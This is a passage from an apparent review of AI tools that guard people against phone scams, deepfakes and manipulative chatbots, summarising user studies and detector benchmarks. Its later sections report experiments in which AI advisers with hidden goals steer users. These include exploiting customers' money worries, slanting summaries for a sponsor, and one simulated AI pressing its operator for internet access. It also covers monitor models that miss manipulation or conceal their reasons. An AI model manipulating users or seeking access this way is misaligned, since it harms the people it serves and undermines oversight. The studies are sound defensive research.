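Detectors should be compared with the people they are meant to help. Adnan and colleagues showed 12 conversations to 100 unaided people, who correctly identified 73.5% of the scams but recognised only 49.5% of the honest conversations as safe. They answered "not sure" 21.6% of the time. The researchers tested their system on different conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between people and the system is large enough to suggest that a good detector could help people avoid mistaking honest conversations for scams.

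Spotting a scam and responding safely turned out to be different skills. The researchers also asked participants what they would do if a conversation involved pressure, secrecy or an urgent payment. Most (83%) said they would stop and check through an official channel, while 17% chose something risky, such as paying quickly. The risky group had identified scams about as accurately as the others (62% against 61%). That group had only 17 people, but the result suggests that an assistant should not be judged only by whether its users recognise fraud.

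SCRIPTMIND measured only whether people recognised a scam. Kim and colleagues recruited 98 adults in Korea and analysed the answers of 90, in three groups of 30. Each person listened on headphones to the same simulated call from a supposed investigator at the Seoul prosecutors' office, who claimed that police had found bank accounts in the listener's name at a crime scene. One group got no warning. Another saw a single warning when the caller asked for bank details. The third saw a warning with the police logo at every stage, along with the model's prediction of what the caller would say next. Seeing the caller's next line before he says it is meant to make listeners realise that he is following a script.

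After each stage, the participants rated the caller from 1 (certainly an investigator) to 7 (certainly a scammer).

| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning, at stage 4 | Warning and prediction at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller introduces the case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. He links the listener to the crime | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. He sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
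| 4. He asks for bank details | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. He threatens a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed statistically significantly only at stages 4 and 5. Kim and colleagues conclude that repeated predictions work better than a single warning, which they found had no significant effect. But they based the finding about the single warning on average suspicion over the whole call, including three stages before the warning appeared. By the end of the call, the single warning had raised suspicion by 1.2 points and the repeated predictions by 1.3. The experiment therefore gives good reason to warn people when a caller asks for bank details, but little evidence that predicting the caller's next line adds much.

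Suspicion fell to its lowest point in stage 3 in all three groups, even among people who saw police warnings throughout. Being told that the interview was official and on the record seems to have reassured participants. Warnings might work less well on real victims, since these participants knew from the start that the call could be a scam and reported only moderate anxiety.

Every call in the experiment was a scam, and participants saw only predictions from the assistant that the researchers had judged accurate. The experiment therefore can't show whether the warnings made people better at telling scammers from real prosecutors or just more suspicious of any official who calls. Participants weren't asked to hand over anything of their own, and the published results cover how suspicious they were, but not whether they would have hung up.

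The second study by Adnan and colleagues comes closer to measuring behaviour. In a simulated chat, 45 people each used the detector on 12 conversations and said what they would do. In response to 270 scam warnings, they chose a safe action 86.7% of the time, chose to continue the conversation 7.4% of the time and were unsure the rest of the time. When they disagreed with the warning, they still chose a safe action 66.7% of the time and chose to continue 21.2% of the time.

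The study had no control group, so it doesn't show how many participants would have acted safely anyway. Among the unaided participants, 83% had said they would stop and check. This is only a rough comparison because they were answering a different question, but it suggests that most people choose the safe option when nothing is at stake, which leaves little room for a warning to improve on it. Participants also reported more trust in AI advice after using the system, up from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5. No participant's rating fell on any of the four measures, and the researchers suspect that people were being polite.

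The results on timing are more promising. When participants recognised a scam, the detector had already flagged it 69% of the time. An early warning could therefore reach people before they have sent money or grown attached to the scammer.

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested an assistant that writes what a scammer would say next, so that the user can compare it with what the other person actually writes. A match is reason to worry, because in an honest chat the scammer's lines soon look out of place. Users got better at detecting scams, especially fake job offers, but those most at risk were often the least receptive to AI help. A study of volunteers who are happy to try a new app will therefore probably overstate the benefit for everyone else.

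### Evidence from phones in use

The experiments leave open whether warnings save money, which only data from real calls can settle. What Google has published doesn't settle it either.

Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes the experience of Majik B., an IT professional in California. A caller who seemed to be from his bank knew his name and address and asked about a suspicious charge. Majik knew how such scams work but stayed on the line until his Pixel showed a warning. He then hung up, opened his bank's app and found no such charge. This is a single success that Google chose to publish, but it shows how a warning can help without being certain, by giving someone a reason to check.

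Google says that Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That figure counts everything the software blocked or flagged, whether or not it was a scam or would have fooled anyone, so more false alarms would make it larger.

Other figures come from research that Google commissioned or paid for. In a YouGov survey of 5,100 smartphone users in the United States, India and Brazil, Android users reported receiving fewer scam texts than iPhone users and felt better protected, according to Google. Android and iPhone users may attract different scammers, and fewer scam texts would reflect filtering, not warnings during calls. Counterpoint Research counted AI protections in ten areas on Android and two on the iPhone, but this compares features, not how much fraud they prevent. Leviathan Security Group rated Android phones highest for protection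 against fraud in an evaluation that Google funded. Google also reports, based partly on a survey of early users, that its call alerts have helped people avoid scams, but it gives no numbers or estimate of the money saved.

Google could measure this by switching the feature on for a random half of the users who agree to take part and working with banks to compare the two groups' confirmed fraud losses. Even an accurate detector might not reduce losses much, since British banks' on-screen warnings often fail to stop customers from paying. A warning during the call comes earlier, before the customer has decided to pay, but it has to compete for the customer's attention while the scammer is still talking.

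## How well deepfakes can be detected

A deepfake detector checks whether a microphone or camera recorded a real person or event, whereas a scam detector checks the words of a conversation. A personal assistant can look for traces that AI software leaves in audio or images, check a signed record or watermark, or contact the supposed speaker through another channel. These methods can help because people are poor at spotting deepfakes on their own.

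### What people notice unaided

*As good as chance*, a 2024 analysis that pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people's average accuracy in detecting deepfakes was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images, and none of these results was clearly better than guessing. Training, AI support and other aids raised the average to 65%.

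Many of those papers used older fakes. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues showed about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers recognised 76% of the real clips. They spotted 74.5% of fakes from an older type of benchmark, mostly swapped or animated faces, but only 52.6% of those from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They called 25% of one generator's clips fake, about the same as the 24% of real clips they wrongly called fake.

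Voices matter more in calls like Del Mastro's. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Knowing the speaker may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people recognised that a voice was a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

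People also mistake real voices for fakes. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 recordings of scam scripts to 22 people, who were right 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI voices for human and five of the eight human voices for AI. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 young adults and found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy for faces but not for voices. If the same is true of familiar voices, a mother's certainty that she is hearing her daughter is weak evidence that the voice is real.

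### Traces in images and video

Developers build a trace detector by training a model on files labelled real or fake until it learns patterns that distinguish them. A high score means that a file resembles the fakes in the training data, so a fake from a new generator that leaves different traces may score low. Compression, which discards detail to make a file smaller, can also remove traces. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement could significantly reduce detectors' performance. Attackers can also make small changes to a file that defeat otherwise good detectors.

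*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half their usual score on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people shared on social media in 2024, and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on it. Part of the problem was poor tuning. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted a simple open model and reached 81%, almost matching the best commercial detector's 82% (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*).

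Newer fakes have widened the gap again. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors on clips from the new generators. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, with evidence of how each was made, and 638 genuine photographs. The table shows how some of the strongest detectors performed on older benchmarks and on these two sets. The video scores give the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. The image scores are the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted. On both scales, 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

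| Detector | Older benchmarks | New fakes |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG (video) | 94 | 50 |
| PwTF-DVD (video) | 92 | 63 |
| GenD-PE (video) | 90 | 70 |
| PE-518 (images) | 95 | 61 |
| PE-336 (images) | 92 | 56 |

The video detectors had all been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, which explains much of their failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from one recent generator, it scored at least 93 on three of the four commercial generators but did no better than before on the fourth. Retraining it on another generator's clips lowered its average score. Developers therefore have to keep retraining detectors, and can't be sure which clips will improve them.

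Detectors can still pick up signs of a deepfake that people can't. The generator whose clips fooled the volunteers most often was among the easier ones for software to detect, and three detectors scored between 80 and 84 on its clips.

General-purpose AI models scored an average of 73 on the circulating images, compared with 58 for conventional image detectors and 60 for language models adapted to forensic work. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 79. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs. Newer models may do better. Some of the general-purpose models' success came from knowledge about the event. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire.

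Captions and watermarks around a picture also helped. Yu and colleagues cropped 126 fakes out of posts or collages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught 62% of them before cropping and 34% afterwards. A private scam offers fewer such clues. For example, an assistant won't find a news report that shows whether a photograph of a stranger's hospital bed is genuine.

Small edits are particularly hard to spot. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, leaving almost everything else unchanged, and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared.

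### Phone calls and live video

Phone networks compress speech heavily, which distorts the traces that detectors use. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) tested a detector that used 36 acoustic features. Compression raised its error rate from 9.5% to 23.5%, measured at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors caused by two AI-based compression methods at low data rates were mainly genuine voices mistaken for fakes.

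The most realistic test is Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti et al., 2025), in which 80 people called a staged bank call centre and improvised honest and fraudulent conversations. The "fraudsters" used voice-generation tools of their choice and either fed the audio directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. Detectors trained only on the usual research recordings did much worse on these calls. After the researchers added compressed audio and recordings made over real phone lines to the training data, the best overall system caught 88.2% of the directly fed voices and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine voices.

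Those are good results for a bank that can follow an alarm with a security question. But if one in 1,000 calls to a personal phone were a fraud using a cloned voice, only 7% or 8% of the warnings would be right. The caller in this test was also pretending to be a customer, whereas a family's detector has to judge a voice that sounds like a crying relative. *SENTRY* (2026) argues that a verdict must also come within the first seconds of a call to be useful. Microsoft's figures average decisions made after two to 15 seconds of speech, so they partly reflect this time limit.

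On a video call, software can replace the caller's face with someone else's in real time. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes software that estimates which point on the caller's screen the face is looking at. This is a clue that a recorded video wouldn't offer, because on a live call the victim's computer has the image it is showing the caller. But honest callers also look at notes or a second monitor.

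Another approach is to ask the caller to do something that face-swapping software may render badly. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tests such requests against real-time face swaps. Both approaches exploit faults in current software, so better software could defeat them. The finance worker in Hong Kong could have checked his video call by ringing one of the colleagues he saw on it, however good the fake was.

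### Signed records and watermarks

An assistant can check a file's stated origin instead of looking for signs of forgery. Under the Content Credentials standard, from the industry group C2PA, a file carries a signed record that can show which camera or AI system made it and what edits followed. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and Adobe's software and some image generators also add these records.

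A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the record since it was signed. It doesn't prove that the scene is true, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. For example, a camera could sign an authentic photograph of a staged car accident. Changes to the picture itself can also go unnoticed, because the standard lets a file exclude certain parts from the check, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains.

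Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A genuine photograph sent through a messaging app may arrive without one, so an assistant that treated every missing record as suspicious would raise many false alarms. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone can also replace the original record with a false one, or paste the standard's logo onto a picture. The logo would not fool software that checks the signature and the signer, but it might fool a person.

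A watermark is a hidden pattern in the picture or sound itself. It holds less information than a signed record but survives more processing, and it can contain a pointer to the full record. Finding a generator's watermark is good evidence that the generator made or altered the file. But editing with AI can weaken the pattern, and a criminal who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can avoid adding one. A missing watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a file wasn't made with AI. Signed records and watermarks work best for people who want to prove where their pictures came from, which scammers don't want to do. They also don't help with an ordinary phone call, which arrives as live sound with no file to inspect.

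### Checking through another channel

Ringing a relative back or asking for a code word avoids the problem of judging the voice. Google automated part of this in June 2026 with a feature called fake call detection, which Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026) describe in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*. It works as follows:

1. When a contact calls, the contact's phone silently sends an encrypted confirmation to the phone that is ringing.
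2. If no confirmation arrives, the receiving phone asks the contact's phone whether it is making a call.
3. If the answer is no, the receiving phone tells its user to hang up.

This feature closes part of the gap left by Google's Scam Detection, which doesn't check calls from contacts. It is on by default, and a better voice clone can't defeat it because it doesn't analyse the voice. But both people need Google's phone app and RCS, a newer standard for text messaging. If the contact's phone is off, it presumably can't respond. A caller who uses an unknown number, as Del Mastro's did, avoids the check.

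The check shows whether the call is coming from the contact's phone, but not who is holding it or whether they are telling the truth, so a thief with a stolen phone would pass.

Criminals can also take over the second channel. The mobile industry association GSMA's *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection* describes malicious apps in South Korea that intercept a victim's calls and redirect emergency calls to the criminals. A victim with such an app on their phone could ring the police to check a story and reach the scammer's accomplice. Calling from somebody else's phone would be safer.

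### Tools that people can use now

South Korea has some of the most developed consumer tools. The phone company LG Uplus offers a call app, ixi-O, that analyses audio on the phone itself and warns users about synthetic voices and suspicious conversations. The Asia Business Daily reports that KT, a rival, has added similar voice detection to its Whowho app, which is open to Android users on any carrier.

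GSMA reports, using LG Uplus's own figures, that ixi-O flagged more than 5,500 calls with manipulated voices within a month of the feature's launch and prevented an estimated KRW290 billion in losses. That is about KRW53 million per flagged call, and the total is about 2.7 times what South Korea lost to voice phishing in an average month in the first half of 2025. The estimate isn't plausible, because it assumes that nearly every flagged call would otherwise have led to a very large theft.

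Public tools have done worse in independent tests. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (2026), Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues had professional investigators try six tools on authentic, altered and AI-generated images. Tools that help an analyst inspect an image caught most of the fakes but also cast doubt on many genuine pictures. Automatic classifiers wrongly flagged few genuine pictures but missed many fakes. The investigators were more accurate than all the automated tools. One investigator classified 94% of 250 images correctly, compared with 79% for the best classifier, according to *How to Evaluate Deepfake Detection Tools* (2026), a guide by the security company Adaptive Security. These results are consistent with the poor results for ordinary people, because the investigators were trained and examined still images without a scammer hurrying them.

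For audio, the German broadcaster DW tried three free detectors, Hiya, DeepfakeTotal and DeepFake-O-Meter, and says that journalists still lack a dependable tool.

### Why a fake is not always a fraud

Bitdefender's phone app RealCheck checks a video for signs of manipulation and, separately, for signs of a scam (Vargas, 2026, *Deepfake scams are getting uglier, and Bitdefender now has an app*). Checking for them separately is sensible because either can occur without the other.

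Much fraud involves no synthetic media, so even a perfect deepfake detector would not catch it. Yu and colleagues point out that a genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story. For example, a thief could collect donations for this week's flood using a real picture of one from ten years ago. The detector would also correctly identify a human con artist's voice on the phone as human, and a user who took that as reassurance would be worse off than one without a detector.

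Synthetic voices often have legitimate uses. A man who has lost his speech to illness might use a device that speaks in a copy of his old voice. A dubbed film may use an AI version of the actor's voice, and many companies use AI voices for customer service. Clones may also help people with strong accents. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners found clones of accented speakers easier to understand than the originals, though less like the person.

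Honest uses of synthetic voices limit how well even a flawless deepfake detector can identify fraud. Suppose, hypothetically, that out of every 1,000 calls, one is a fraud using a cloned voice and 20 are honest calls using synthetic voices, such as a clinic's automated reminders. The detector would flag all 21 calls, but only one would be a fraud. As honest uses spread, a warning that a voice is synthetic will be weaker evidence of fraud.

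A warning that a voice is AI-generated is most useful when the caller's story depends on a particular person speaking live. Del Mastro's daughter had no reason to use a voice generator, so a reliable warning would have almost proved that the caller was lying. A result of "real" would have proved much less, because he could have played an old recording of her crying.

An assistant can sometimes recognise a scam from the request alone. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) mentions investment scams that use fake videos of the governor of the Bank of Italy. An assistant could identify these scams without analysing the videos, because central bank governors don't sell investments to the public. Abigail's daughter realised "Steve" was a fraud because he used a deepfake, but a con man who showed his own face could have courted Abigail in the same way and taken the same money.

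## Whether an AI assistant can protect people from manipulative persuasion

In two 2026 experiments, an AI system that exposed a manipulative adviser during the conversation cut the adviser's influence by more than half. In the only one that also tested honest advisers, the warnings put some people off good advice. Such false alarms are hard to avoid because a manipulative argument can consist entirely of true statements, and an honest adviser can be very insistent.

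### The warden experiment

For the warden study, Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online. Each person made four decisions, each after a chat with an AI adviser. Two of the advisers were honest, and the other two had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker of two candidates hired. Some participants had a warden, an AI model that sent them private notes during the chats. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the advisers, and the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash played the warden.

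The dishonest advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The 65.4% probably overstates the advisers' influence, because some participants would have chosen badly anyway. No group decided without an adviser, so we don't know how many. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a warden.

| Decision | What the dishonest adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | What the warden did when the adviser was honest |
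|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Put some users off the best fund |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points | Led users to offer single files instead of a folder |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy that would probably pay less | 38 points | Moved users towards the better strategy |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points (could be chance) | Mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

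The warden helped least with hiring, although without a warden the dishonest adviser did about as well there as in the other decisions. This is probably because the warden could check something concrete in the other decisions, such as a payoff or a list of folders, while comparing two candidates is largely a matter of judgment.

When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. The study had only about 240 honest conversations, so by a rough calculation the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to nearly 20 points. Some of the loss was harmless, because users who refused to open a folder to an honest coding assistant usually sent it the files it needed.

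Whether such a warden does more good than harm depends on what share of advisers are dishonest. It prevented 35 bad decisions in every 100 dishonest conversations and caused 8.6 in every 100 honest ones. If all bad decisions were equally harmful, the warden would do as much good as harm when about one adviser in five was dishonest. The threshold would be lower where manipulation does more harm than excessive caution, as it does when someone hands over all their files. Far fewer than one in five calls are scams, but that proportion may be realistic for the chatbots that companies use to sell things. A warden therefore makes more sense in a shop's chat window than in a conversation with friends.

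### What the simulations add

To test more variations, the researchers replaced the human decision-maker with a language model and ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The 14 scenarios included a salesperson who pushes an unnecessary subscription on a charity and an AI that tries to talk its operator into giving it internet access. In the main comparison, a warden cut the dishonest advisers' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also cut the honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 points, so its benefit would outweigh its harm only if more than about two in five advisers were dishonest.

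These percentages are a poor guide to how people would respond, because the simulated decision-makers were harder to manipulate than the human participants and followed the warden's advice much more closely when the adviser was dishonest. The simulations are more useful for comparing one warden with another.

A warden didn't have to be as capable as the adviser. The researchers tested seven model families, always using the strongest model in each as the adviser. The adviser succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden that used the weakest model and 10.8% against one that used the strongest. Noticing that someone keeps pushing after a refusal may simply take less skill than arguing well. Among the weak wardens, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemma 3 4B best balanced stopping dishonest advisers with leaving honest ones alone. Gemma 3 4B is an open-weight model small enough to run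 on a user's own device, so a warden that uses it need not send private conversations to a company.

Dishonest advisers also succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. Such details may matter less to people than to the simulated decision-makers, since in experiments by Orchinik and Rand a general warning protected people's political opinions about as well as a specific one. Telling the simulated decision-makers to be sceptical, without a warden, also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

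The warden sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings when the adviser was dishonest as when it was honest, but medium-risk warnings were more common when the adviser was honest. A designer could therefore try showing only the high-risk warnings. That might remove many false alarms but also some early warnings, and nobody has tested it on people.

### Labels on tactics and motives

The second experiment tested DISARM, an interface that labels manipulation inside the chat window. As *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic about which they had no firm view. The AI had a harmful hidden goal connected to the topic. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Of the participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM, which worked as follows:

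1. After the AI's third reply, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen. It stated that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply.
2. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply described the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
3. A user who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (such as flattery), an explanation of how it might work on the reader, and the hidden incentive it might serve.
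4. A summary in the corner, in the style of a nutrition label, gave the share of replies that used a tactic and listed the motives behind them. It also described what a healthier assistant would have done.

The researchers had first tried a more detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat. In 12 trial interviews, people noticed the tags but mostly ignored the panel because there was too much to read. They also lost interest in the labels when the AI's manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main experiment.

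Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal with the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM, 78% less. DISARM users also trusted the AI's intentions less (3.5 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale) and saw its advice as more biased. Their plans to follow the advice also changed, but less than their opinion of the AI.

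Even with the labels on screen, about 40% of DISARM users' messages showed no resistance. Another 28% argued with the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. People who offered no resistance tended to move further towards the AI's goal, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

The researchers instructed the AI to choose a tactic and a motive before it wrote each reply, and DISARM's labels came from that plan, so it did not have to detect anything. A real manipulator would not share its plan. Two of the researchers had also tried labelling 100 replies independently from the text alone, but they agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels matched theirs hardly better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11, so the researchers abandoned this approach.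 The 78% is therefore an estimate of how much perfect labels would help, and an assistant that had to infer the labels from the text would do worse.

The experiment also had no honest adviser, because both groups talked to the same manipulative AI. A participant who ignored everything the AI said would have had the best possible result. The notice that the chatbot could be manipulative may have produced much of the effect just by making people suspicious, as a short written warning does. After the researchers revealed the AI's goal, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among DISARM users, which suggests that some of their suspicion spread to systems that had not manipulated them.

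Labels from the company that runs a chatbot seem to achieve less. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products to shoppers. About 22% of shoppers reported noticing any bias or promotion, compared with 40% when the sponsorship was explicitly labelled and 15% when the chatbot concealed its intent. A "sponsored" label is easy to overlook, and it doesn't show which sentence is persuasive.

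### What a monitor can tell from the conversation

A warden reads an adviser's messages, but the evidence that the adviser is wrong is often not in those messages. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this matters when one language model checks another's work. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant found three passages on the subject and answered that they didn't establish the cost. A judge model that saw only this answer approved it in three separate runs. When the judge could also see the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

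On a larger collection of claims, three judge models scored between 56.5 and 58.7 without the source material and between 77.5 and 79.5 with it, where 50 is no better than guessing. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a stronger judge did not close the gap. The judges were looking for factual errors, not manipulation, but an assistant protecting a user also lacks information it needs when a broker does not disclose a commission.

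Feedback from a judge that can't see the source could be worse than no feedback. When a model revised its answers on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the original instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told it to revise without any feedback, it met 87%. A person who trusts a badly informed warden could likewise be worse off than with no warden. Participants in the warden study gave theirs an average trust rating of 3.9 out of 5.

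Kumar and colleagues also found that judges caught almost as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with the full text. But a plausible document on the wrong subject increased false alarms by more than half. This suggests that a warden should look up the fund's fees instead of relying on the chat, and should stay silent if it isn't sure it has found the right fund.

Some manipulation is visible in the conversation itself. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied assistants on company websites that use a customer's weakness against them. In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no instructions from the airline, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline told it to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead, "considering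 how tight things are right now".

The researchers count a reply as exploitative if it uses what the customer has disclosed as a reason to take the company's option, decide at once or stop asking other people. Sympathy and arguments based on the option's merits don't count. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday situations. When told to push the company's option, 14 of the models did so, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which pushed the option in no more than 2.1% of its replies.

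Detectors trained on these replies distinguished exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, or 83% if they also saw the customer's message. General-purpose models without that training averaged 62% at best. Half of the test replies were exploitative. If one in ten real sales pushes were exploitative, and the detector had the same error rate on exploitative and ordinary ones, about a third of the 83% detector's alarms would be correct.

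The detectors also missed more of the exploitative replies when the customer really was vulnerable, probably because a kind reply to a distressed person uses many of the same words as an exploitative one. They did worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not been trained on. When the company had told the model to hide its goal, they could hardly distinguish pushes ordered by the company from those that came from the model's own preference. A customer can reject a bad argument without knowing who ordered it, but a regulator needs that information to punish the company.

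Jiang and colleagues' detectors did much better than the failed DISARM classifier, which had to name one of 17 tactics. The detectors had a narrower task, and an outsider can check their answers against the customer's own words. A personal assistant is well placed to make this check because it sees both sides of the conversation and may already know that its user is short of money.

### Telling manipulation from a good argument

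The warden made its worst mistakes in the investment task, where participants had to choose one of three simulated funds and earn as much as they could. A fund called Anchor had the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In one conversation, a dishonest broker kept recommending a fund called Harbor and played down the importance of expected value. The warden correctly advised the user to stick to their own calculations, which favoured Anchor.

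Honest brokers recommended Anchor. Some participants cared more about avoiding the worst outcome, and the warden encouraged their caution and presented the broker's advice as possible manipulation. In one note, the warden complained that the broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor" and had asked a leading question.

The correct warning referred to a calculation that the user could check. The false alarm described only the broker's manner, and an honest adviser who is sure of the answer will also repeat it. With the payoffs, the warden could have calculated the expected values and found that the broker was right. A sensible rule would be for the assistant to warn only when it can name a false claim, a missing fact or an undisclosed interest. The warden's instructions already prohibited intervening on speculation, so the rule would need some enforcement, for example by making the warden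 quote the claim it objects to.

The warden also needed to know what its user wanted. Caution was a mistake in this task only because the goal was the highest return. A retired person can reasonably prefer a lower return to the risk of a large loss, and a broker who keeps arguing against that choice may well be steering them.

Checking facts would miss slant that comes from the order and wording of true statements. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave language models six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. The models wrote one short summary to help someone decide under neutral instructions, and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a bank that wanted customers to invest. Even with a goal, they included about 99% of the facts on both sides. But they tended to put the favourable facts first and describe the others more gently,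 so that a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". All 12 model configurations shifted their wording in the institution's favour. The effect was among the strongest in finance and close to zero in legal matters.

The researchers could see this slant because they had a neutral summary for comparison. Jiang and colleagues similarly recorded what each model recommended before giving it a company's goal. An assistant could do the same for its user by putting the same question and facts to a model without such a goal and showing where the recommendations differ. It wouldn't have to decide whether the adviser was manipulative. The neutral answer is fairly stable for simple choices. In Jiang and colleagues' two-option scenarios, a model without a goal clearly preferred one option in 96% of cases.

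A user may not need a second model. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that short prompts from the user can counter a chatbot's instructions to recommend a sponsored product. The most effective prompt reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. Asking for a table presumably helps because it shows the price of a sponsored flight next to that of a cheaper one.

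These methods work best when the user has a clear goal and can get the facts from somewhere other than the adviser. If the broker invents the payoffs, the table will be wrong. Many political questions have no neutral recommendation, and an assistant that recommended an answer would be taking a side. It could still check claims and add facts the persuader left out, which would be useful against chatbots that persuade by listing many claims, some of them false.

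### Whether the warden is itself a persuader

The warden changed the outcome of about 35 in every 100 conversations with a dishonest adviser. That makes it a powerful persuader, and it won't always be right. It also has advantages that a manipulator would want. It speaks to the user privately, it presents itself as being on the user's side, and the adviser never sees the accusation and so can't answer it. The honest brokers had no chance to explain why they kept recommending Anchor.

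The warden may also be biased without showing it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges preferred answers with recent dates and answers attributed to experts, but almost never mentioned either factor in their explanations. A warden with the same habit might trust a scammer who poses as a specialist, then give its user a plausible explanation that omits the real reason. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden could be more suspicious of some social groups or value systems than others.

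The interests of the company that makes an assistant could also affect its advice. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how a model's own values affect its answers, includes a test in which a user is thinking of investing in the company that made the model and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. A low estimate would favour the investment, and the test checks whether the model acknowledges its connection to the company. An assistant that commented on a broker's advice about shares in its maker would have the same conflict of interest.

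The usual reply is that people choose their warden, know what it is for and can ignore its advice. An honest warden persuades without manipulating, because it doesn't misrepresent facts, hide its aim or exploit weaknesses in judgment. It is like a friend who comes along when you buy a car and says the price is too high.

This answers the moral objection if the conditions hold. They would hold less well for a warden that came with the phone and was on by default, or for one whose stated reasons weren't its real ones. The freedom to ignore advice also means less to someone who has learned to rely on that advice. DISARM's mandatory notice interrupted people whether or not they wanted it, though they could then ignore the labels.

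But an honest warden can still be wrong. The participant who abandoned the best fund lost out even though nobody had tried to mislead them. Researchers should therefore measure a warden's influence as they would any other persuader's, by testing it on both good and bad advice and counting how often it changes the user's mind in each case. Designers could also reduce its influence by having it ask a question, such as what fee the broker earns on the fund, before it gives a verdict. The user could then ask the broker, who would have a chance to reply.

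### Rewriting messages in neutral language

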